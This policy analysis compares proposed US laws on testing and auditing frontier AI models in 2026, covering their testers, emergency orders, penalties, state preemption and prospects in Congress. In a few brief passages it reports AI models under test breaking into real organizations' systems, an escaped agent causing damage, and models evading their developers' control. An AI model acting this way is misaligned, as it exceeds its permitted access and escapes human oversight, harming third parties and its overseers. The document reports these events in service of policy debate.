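The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, and it does not treat sending a model to an outside evaluator as deployment. S. 2938 leaves both points open.

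The bill also lets a Commerce official raise the thresholds by rule, without the joint resolution that DOE would need to change them. The official may not lower them, but must consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the thresholds. The Commerce Department therefore could not bring a dangerous smaller model under the law, and neither could DOE under S. 2938.

### What the auditors would judge

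In the second tier, an auditor checks each year whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The IVO instead judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough, and it can see unredacted records at any time.

Under the bill, a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

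This is narrower than S. 2938's list of adverse AI incidents, which includes the erosion of labor markets, but the balancing test could be very permissive. Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $10 billion in benefits, with a 10% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass, although few people would accept those odds from a chemical plant. The Commerce Department could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but it would have to reconcile them with the definition.

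To get a license, an IVO would submit its methods, its staff's qualifications, and a procedure for getting problems corrected. The government would also have to find it independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find.

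A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors, receive the reports and write three sets of rules within 180 days. The bill creates this position in a definition, and Trahan's summary has no section that sets up an office, staff or budget for it. This is the main criticism in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. S. 2938 also provides no funding, but DOE already has laboratories and employees to reassign.

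### Emergency orders and the missing decision

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

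The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate. The developer can also demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. These terms would address several objections that developers could raise to S. 2938, which has no hearing and no time limit.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in June, it did not publicly give its reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to write them down, along with the conditions for lifting the order. A future administration might still issue an export directive and cite concern about foreign access, which is arguably a separate ground.

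Critics object that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a release, whether the government should block the model. An IVO assesses the company on an ongoing basis, and no assessment is tied to a release date. If the IVO reports that the safeguards are inadequate but sees no imminent danger, it doesn't have to refer the model to the Secretary, and the Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral. The developer's framework has to explain how the company reviews its own test results before deploying a model, so the decision to release stays with the company unless the Secretary intervenes. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a generally favorable post on LessWrong, describes the bill as essentially about visibility.

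Supporters can answer that an IVO with constant access might see a dangerous model months before its release, and that an emergency order can apply to a model still in development. The government must also specify in its rules on IVOs when corrective action is mandatory, which might give an auditor's findings more force than the bill does. The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may also be easier to meet than it appears, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that a finished model able to help build a weapon is a present risk from the day training ends. A judge might well reply that Congress included the word "imminent" to set a stricter requirement.

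None of this requires the Secretary to examine a model. If the office were short of staff, or the Secretary were friendly with the developer, the model would be released by default.

### The November revision

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service carried the announcement). Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, but Trahan says the two are still talking.

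The clearest change is that the July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's summary named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill was aimed at, which leaves some doubt about whether "new" spares duties that states had already enacted. States could keep general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors, and conditions on their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal act.

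The revision does not preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of three bills for the news site Transformer. This brings the revision closer to what Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies requested in September, which was a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The three journalists found the revised bill the least prescriptive of those they compared. It still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block a dangerous model, but sets no binding federal safety standards. They describe only Senator Schiff's bill as requiring approval before release, so the criticism about the missing decision seems to apply to the revised bill too.

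### The Warner, Schatz and Kim bill

Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, all Democrats, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and give the government access to a model 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in the White House framework. S. 2938 does not guarantee evaluators a minimum amount of time.

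Press accounts differ on whether the NSA would conduct the assessments. Both versions may be partly right, because a board in the Commerce Department could oversee the process and leave the technical work to the NSA, much as the June order divides responsibility among several agencies. The NSA's role would affect what developers learn about the tests, because the agency is much more secretive about its methods than NIST.

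The Secure AI Development Act, which Warner introduced on July 21, would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The text of a Warner bill from the same month would give the Commerce Secretary 90 days to create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The July text defines a frontier model by its abilities and sets no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A system that combines several models also counts. The definition would cover some cases that S. 2938 misses, such as small distilled models and groups of small models working together. But a company cannot calculate in advance whether its model qualifies, and the definition gives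 companies the incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about, to avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get permission from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing them. Private verification organizations would assess the models. The bill would not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They do not say how much a developer would owe for releasing a model without approval.

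In September, Schiff (2026) said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. He noted that some of the largest companies were asking for regulation, but he wanted a law requiring monitors at every company.

Licensing removes the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act because it requires a decision about each model. It also means that a slow regulator delays the release of good models along with bad ones, whereas under a system of emergency orders, developers can release models that nobody has reviewed.

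How serious that delay would be depends on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI policy blueprint that also contains a gate, concludes that the gate would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with frontier releases. An understaffed regulator could approve models after a superficial review, which would make the license worth little.

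An approval requirement would also be easier to challenge in court than S. 2938. The government could not argue that it was asking only for cooperation, because an official would be judging the model itself. If publishing weights counts as speech, requiring approval would look much more like a prior restraint.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or start using them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

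Testing before internal use is a large change from S. 2938, whose release ban does not cover such use. The SAFE AI Act goes further still by letting CAISI require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

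The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could make OpenAI pay for the damage from the July attack, though how easily would depend on the final wording, especially whether Hugging Face had to prove that OpenAI was careless. Developers would be liable even for harm that no evaluator predicted. They would also have a reason to build safer tests, since an escaped agent would cost them money even if no regulator noticed.

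In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties but give no amounts. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text.

Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three they compared, but think its timing is its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on December 15, 2026, routine testing would begin around June 2028, several generations of models later. Until the evaluators arrived, the emergency power would be hard to use well, because the Secretary would have to decide which models to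 halt based on voluntary tests and whatever else came to light.

### Private auditors or government testers

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act leave assessment to private organizations, while S. 2938 and the SAFE AI Act give it mainly to the government. One argument for private auditors is that they could attract talent. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says that former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and researchers from AI safety institutes could all set up firms under the FRONTIER Act. These firms could pay market salaries, which CAISI cannot, and each would build a track record.

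*Policy Gradients* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, says he expects competing verifiers to keep up with AI better than fixed rules would, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

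Competition can also work against safety if developers choose their auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch agencies, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that their income would depend less on pleasing the companies.

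The FRONTIER Act tries to address this objection with rules on conflicts of interest, reports on where an IVO's money comes from, and a yearly review of the market by Congress's audit office. An IVO that passed an unsafe model could lose its license and therefore its whole business, which is more than the rating agencies risked. But perhaps only five developers in the country would have to hire an IVO, so an IVO that lost one client could lose a fifth of its potential market, and that loss would come sooner than any action on its license.

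The small number of developers also weakens the case for a market of private assessors. OpenAI's blueprint proposes building a network of them from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that for roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Government testers can also use weapons secrets that few private firms could obtain. An IVO may subcontract specialized parts of its work, but someone with a security clearance still has to write the test questions and judge the answers.

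Defenders of private auditing can cite the White House's interference with CAISI in 2026. A licensed auditor would be harder to silence, though an administration that disliked its findings could try to revoke its license. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may also grow too sympathetic to it. Partly for this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can be stationed at one power plant. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would need a similar rule.

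Government testers are better placed to judge whether a model helps with a weapon or a serious cyberattack, where a lenient judgment could be disastrous. Private auditors are better suited to the company-level risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, such as poor protection of weights or safety procedures that nobody follows, because they already do similar work on companies' finances and computer security. A law could use both, and require the government to pay the auditors or assign them.

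Some of this market may appear without a statute. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. If they comply, Congress will soon have some evidence of whether auditors chosen by the companies find problems the companies would prefer not to disclose.

### S. 2938 beside the later bills

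The table gives each bill's main terms as of early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act's row follows the July text except where it mentions the November revision.

| Bill | Who tests | When | What stops a release | Penalty | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (September 29, 2025) | DOE, with outside assessors where feasible | Apparently before release, with no deadline | Failure to participate or to answer DOE's requests | At least $1 million a day | No preemption clause |
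| FRONTIER Act (July 23, 2026) | Licensed private auditors, for the largest developers | Continuously, with no link to a release date | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Preempts new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports; the revision keeps stronger state laws |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim (September 2026) | Press accounts differ on the NSA's role | Access 45 days before release | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
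| MONITOR Act (December 3, 2026) | Private verification organizations | Before release | Lack of approval | Amount unconfirmed | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act (draft of December 2, 2026) | Government evaluators inside companies | Before release or internal use | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties, plus liability to third parties | Keeps stronger state laws |

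S. 2938 is the only one of these bills that places the program in DOE, and the only one that clearly makes release depend on participation alone. Under the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, a developer could cooperate fully and still be barred from releasing its model. The MONITOR Act requires a developer to wait for approval, while the FRONTIER Act lets it proceed until it is told to stop. The SAFE AI Act combines standards for all covered models with a power to stop a particular one.

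The FRONTIER Act would also cap the fine for an ordinary violation at $1 million a day, which is the minimum under S. 2938. A small company that filed a report late could therefore ask for a much lower fine. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be $10 million a day. Over a year, that is $3.65 billion, or 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $36.5 billion. A willful violation of an order would also be a crime.

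S. 2938 would give the government more power to examine models directly than some of these stronger bills would. DOE could request a model's weights, code and training data and run its own tests on them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model but would rely largely on reports from private auditors and the company.

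## Whether a mandate or a contract condition can be adopted

S. 2938 has gone more than 14 months without a committee vote. The president could impose a contract condition without a vote in Congress, but President Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Either a mandate or a contract condition could become possible later.

### From introduction to the September letter

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 at an unpromising time. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had just introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The Senate referred S. 2938 to his committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation and MIRI welcomed S. 2938, and Reason attacked it. Little seems to have happened to it for almost a year, apart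 from Blackburn's cosponsorship in March 2026.

The sponsors had one reason for hope. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws, which Cruz had championed, from a budget bill. Many Republicans were evidently unwilling to shield the industry from all regulation, though leaving the states alone is easier than voting for a federal mandate.

In the summer of 2026, models under test broke into real organizations' systems, and AI company employees began to speak out. More than 1,100 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 open letter asking the government to back an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. In September, several current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees publicly raised concerns about existential risks from their own products, Solender reported. Technology executives also asked for regulation, but PBS News' *Tech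 CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to provide it.

For a few days the Senate seemed close to acting. Gold reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Cruz was working on it with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The negotiators wanted the bill to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026).

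Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in the same week, asking for a vote on S. 2938 and arguing that Congress could not put off legislation on frontier AI much longer. One of those leaders, Thune, can bring a bill to the Senate floor over a committee chairman's objection, but he preferred the bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar. Even about that bill, he told reporters "we'll see" if it "gets any traction", according to Roll Call. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI bill to get a vote before the election.

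The House was even less receptive. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson instead let the House leave for six weeks. He thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated and said that companies could "self-police". He said they were free to slow down, but that a government moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China.

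Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In support, he wrote that China's president had just announced that his country would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that the US government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration had demonstrated that power in June, when it used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. Trump added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which is a poor answer to Hawley, who wants testing to continue whoever is president.

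### September 29: a blocked bill and a voluntary accord

By the end of the month the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to come in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

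On September 29 Senator Warner tried to pass his own bill, with its 45 days of government access before release, by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the committee and the debate, but Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, explains that it fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives his reasons:

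- The bill would put too much authority in the Commerce Department and its new safety board, and Cruz would prefer a role for "independent judges".
- A federal standard must also deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws.
- Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

The third reason was fair, since the bill did not yet have a number and no committee had examined it. Warner and his cosponsors probably knew they would lose. Their request for consent put an objection on the record five weeks before an election, and they may have made it for that reason.

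On the same day, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signers agreed that each company must answer for the safety of its own technology and should earn the trust of its customers and the public. They listed steps for companies to take, including "layers of controls and audits", and added that it might make sense to put these steps into law "over time".

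Trump called the commitment "morally binding". When a reporter asked why technology leaders should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

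Press accounts of the accord describe no government test and no penalty for companies that break it. An outside audit might still be useful, but a company that chooses its own auditor can decide how much the auditor sees, whereas S. 2938 would let DOE decide what to request.

Hawley answered in *The Washington Post* that day, arguing that national security requires mandatory pre-deployment testing of frontier models. He also announced a second bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal hacking laws apply to both.

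The next day he held a hearing on AI agents that hack. He told the senators that an agent is a product, and that its makers should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it shuts down a bank or crashes an emergency room. Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that the other Republicans mostly stayed close to Trump's position. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but did not want to fall behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about transparency and incident reporting, which suggests she might accept a modest bill.

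The hearing could not advance S. 2938 because Hawley chairs a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the bill is not before that committee.

### The midterms and the end of the year

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted a testing law. But it changes who decides which bills get a hearing.

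Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, is most likely to succeed him. She told the Senate in September that the country needs strong federal standards with independent testing, and she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. She has also published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A testing bill would therefore have a much better chance in committee, though perhaps as part of Cantwell's plan rather than as S. 2938.

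In the House, Ted Lieu of California had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won. In October, Democrats were pressing the White House by letter to release its secret testing framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). From January, they will also be able to subpoena officials.

The lame-duck session has so far produced no law, though the sponsors of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts all published new proposals between November 19 and December 3. There is no sign that the Commerce Committee has voted on S. 2938 or on the Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar bill. Republicans who want preemption have a reason to make a deal before they lose the majority, but Democrats who expect better terms in January may refuse. With less than a month left and the holidays in between, S. 2938 will almost certainly lapse when the 119th Congress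 ends on January 3, 2027.

If so, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number and collect cosponsors again, and a committee would have to start over. This would be a smaller setback than it sounds, because the committee has no recorded work on the bill to repeat. The sponsors could also use reintroduction to add what the 2025 text lacks, such as a deadline for DOE and a way to challenge its requests.

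### The votes a mandate needs

A new chair would remove only the first obstacle, because most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Republicans began the 119th Congress with 53 seats, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had supported S. 2938, 13 Republicans would have had to join them. Two, Hawley and Blackburn, are on record supporting it. After their gains, the Democrats will still need some Republican votes, though fewer than 13.

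Hawley could have bypassed the committee by reintroducing the text and having it placed directly on the Senate's calendar, or by offering it as an amendment to another bill. But by custom the majority leader decides which bills on the calendar the Senate takes up, and leaders usually limit the amendments that get a vote. Either route would still require 60 votes if opponents insisted.

The House would then have to pass the same text, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute expects the veto threat to push the new Congress toward light regulation instead of the "heavy-handed" rules that some members want.

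That might favor a bill like S. 2938 over stronger alternatives. The bill makes participation in testing a condition of deployment but gives no official the power to reject a model, and Hawley presents it as adding more process to tests the administration already runs. A president who wanted credit for safety without a licensing system could sign something like it. The minimum fine of $1 million a day and the instruction to recommend licensing would be harder to accept.

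Disagreement over preemption could still prevent a deal. Cruz and the administration want Congress to override state AI laws, partly so that companies don't have to follow many different sets of rules. Many Democrats and safety groups think only the states are regulating AI, and they do not want to give up state laws for a weak federal one. S. 2938 has no preemption clause, so it avoids offending these Democrats and safety groups but does not give Cruz and the administration the override they want. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, has not signed on to the version that keeps stronger state laws, which shows how hard it is to reach a compromise.

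### Supporters, critics and companies

Hawley and Blumenthal agree on the bill but emphasize somewhat different dangers. Hawley usually talks about national security and powerful companies escaping responsibility. Blumenthal has also stressed the bill's clause on civil liberties, competition and jobs. The wider coalition is just as mixed. On September 15, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly. Lori Trahan spoke there too, and said that the Commerce Department should be responsible for AI safety, so that the work is visible to the public instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus".

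Safety groups want more than participation. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September asked for binding standards and evaluation before internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Hawley's subcommittee that the law should require evaluators embedded in companies during development. He also wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Senator Schatz doubts that voluntary promises can work. He said several companies are preparing to go public, and asked whether they would regulate themselves at the expense of "the biggest IPOs in human history".

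Critics in industry and at free-market groups worry that a mandate would delay releases and that trade secrets or model weights could leak from the government. Congress could largely meet both objections by giving DOE a deadline and adding security rules.

Critics also fear that an administration with access to every unreleased model could demand changes unrelated to safety and pressure developers until they complied. This worry seems less speculative now than it did in 2025, because the Pentagon has since cut off Anthropic for keeping limits on military use, and GSA has tried to write a test of ideological neutrality into contracts. But officials did all of this without S. 2938. A statute with published criteria, a deadline and access to a court might restrain such pressure, though one as loosely written as the 2025 text might make it easier to apply.

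The leading companies now ask for some rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his September call for a slowdown. After Hawley's hearing, OpenAI said it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", though Altman had declined Hawley's invitation to testify.

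David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. The charge has some force because a company that already pays for safety testing loses little when Congress requires it, and an established laboratory could withstand a 90-day wait more easily than a startup with three months of cash.

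But most of the proposed rules would apply only to the largest developers, and it is hard to see how blocking a company's training runs would benefit it. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, writing that the industry's leaders were asking for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Private arrangements are also open to capture, perhaps more so, because startups may not be able to read the rules as they could a statute. In August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about frontier rules, and smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rulebook stayed private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

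The companies' political spending is a better guide to their interests than their public statements, though it doesn't all support the same policy. Leading the Future, a political action committee affiliated with OpenAI, planned to spend $125 million on the midterms in support of a national AI framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). A rival, Public First Action, supports candidates who favor regulation. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one, in New York, where Leading the Future opposed its candidate, Alex Bores.

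Both groups seem to have picked many likely winners, so these records are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Fortune (2026) quoted Adam Kovacevich's view that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians that if they lead a push for regulation without the industry's input, they can expect opposition from Leading the Future and help from Public First Action. He doubted that either group would have much influence on the final legislation.

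### What the polls measure

Americans are uneasy about AI, and most favor some regulation. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

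These questions are about feelings. A spring 2025 Gallup survey, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, came closer to measuring support for a policy. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while about 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But "rules" could mean S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act or something much weaker. None of these questions covered whether DOE should test models before release, whether a developer should have to wait for the results, or whether Congress should override state laws.

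A senator who votes against a testing bill therefore goes against public opinion but may not lose votes over it. Few voters chose a candidate because of AI in 2026, and both parties can claim to favor safety. The polls are more useful to the sponsors for reassuring colleagues who fear that their voters would punish them for slowing AI down.

### The same politics applied to a contract condition

In principle, a contract condition is far easier to adopt than a statute, because a president can order one without the approval of a committee, 60 senators or the House. But while Trump is in office, he would have to sign that order, and he could also veto the statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked him for a condition in May 2026, and he chose a voluntary framework in June and a voluntary accord in September. Unless he changes his mind, the president's power to act alone will not help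 supporters until January 2029.

President Trump's order on "unbiased" models shows that he has no objection in principle to using federal purchasing to influence AI companies. There is therefore some chance that another serious incident would persuade him to make testing a condition of federal contracts. An order on contracts would let him act quickly and keep control of the details, and he could describe it as careful buying instead of regulation.

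Congress could also attach the condition to a bill it has to pass, such as the defense authorization act, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. The armed services committees write that act, so the condition would not have to go through the Commerce Committee. Members who dislike one provision usually still vote for the whole bill. Even a veto might not stop it. Trump vetoed the act for fiscal 2021, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him.

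Not every provision can pass as part of the defense bill, though. In late 2025, House leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to it but gave up because too many members objected. A testing condition would have the best chance if it covered only models that the Pentagon buys, because that would look like ordinary defense policy. A condition for every agency, or for models that no agency uses, would attract the same opponents as S. 2938.

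Congress could also use a spending bill to forbid agencies to spend money on frontier models that CAISI has not tested. Such a provision normally expires with the funding, usually after a year, so supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew it annually.

A standalone procurement bill would have fewer advantages. It would probably go to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where Hawley has a seat. But the committee's chairman in this Congress is Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian who is probably no more open to new federal testing than Cruz is.

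| Route | What it takes to adopt | What it takes to end |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 as a standalone law | A committee or a way around it, usually 60 senators, a House majority, and the president or two-thirds of both chambers | Another law, or the seven-year sunset |
| Contract condition in a defense act | A place in the final text, then the same votes for the whole bill | Another law |
| Contract condition in a spending bill | The same | Usually nothing, since it expires with the funding |
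| Contract condition by presidential order | One signature, then months to write a contract clause | One signature, though existing contracts keep the clause until someone changes them |

Executive orders can be short-lived. Biden's AI order, which required companies to report large training runs, lasted less than 15 months. His minimum wage order for contractors survived several court challenges, but his successor revoked it after about four years. A company that expects the next president to drop a testing condition may do the minimum to comply instead of building a permanent testing staff.

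A statute is harder to repeal, but a president can weaken it considerably without repealing it. S. 2938 is particularly vulnerable because developers have to give DOE materials only when DOE asks for them. A reluctant Energy Secretary could set up the program on time, send no requests and write a thin report, and developers could go on releasing models much as before. Congress could hold hearings and threaten the department's budget, but it could not easily make officials investigate thoroughly. A contract condition written into law would be somewhat harder to weaken this way, because if CAISI stopped testing, no model could qualify, and agencies that wanted new models would complain.

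### Would one lead to the other?

Supporters of a mandate might welcome a contract condition as a first step or fear it as a substitute. It could help them by funding the testers, methods and secure facilities that a statute would also need, and by providing actual figures on delay instead of guesses. It would also give tested companies a reason to want the same rule for competitors that don't sell to the government.

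On the other hand, a contract condition that covered most large American laboratories would make a mandate seem much less urgent. Opponents could say that the government was already testing the models that matter. When reporters asked Johnson about legislation on September 29, he similarly pointed to the industry's statement of principles and committed to nothing. But Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sees self-regulation as a beginning. He wants companies to work out a certification scheme that Congress could then partly put into law.

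No government has yet tried a frontier testing condition, so the evidence has to come from other contract rules and from voluntary promises:

- In 1941 President Roosevelt required defense contractors not to discriminate by race. Congress extended a ban to most large private employers in 1964, 23 years later. Trump revoked the main order on contractors in January 2025, but the statute is still in force.
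- In 2011 the Obama administration created FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Congress put it into law in 2022, still only for federal buyers.
- In 2008 President Bush ordered federal contractors to use E-Verify, a system that checks whether employees may work in the United States. Congress has never required it of private employers in general.
- In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test models for security risks before release. No federal testing law has followed.

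Only the first of these four cases led to a general duty on private companies, and the civil rights movement contributed much more to that than the contract rule did. FedRAMP looks like the closest match, because it also tests a technical product before agencies can buy it. It suggests that Congress may eventually make a working contract condition permanent without extending it to companies that don't sell to the government. None of the four cases shows that a contract rule prevented a law that would otherwise have passed, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

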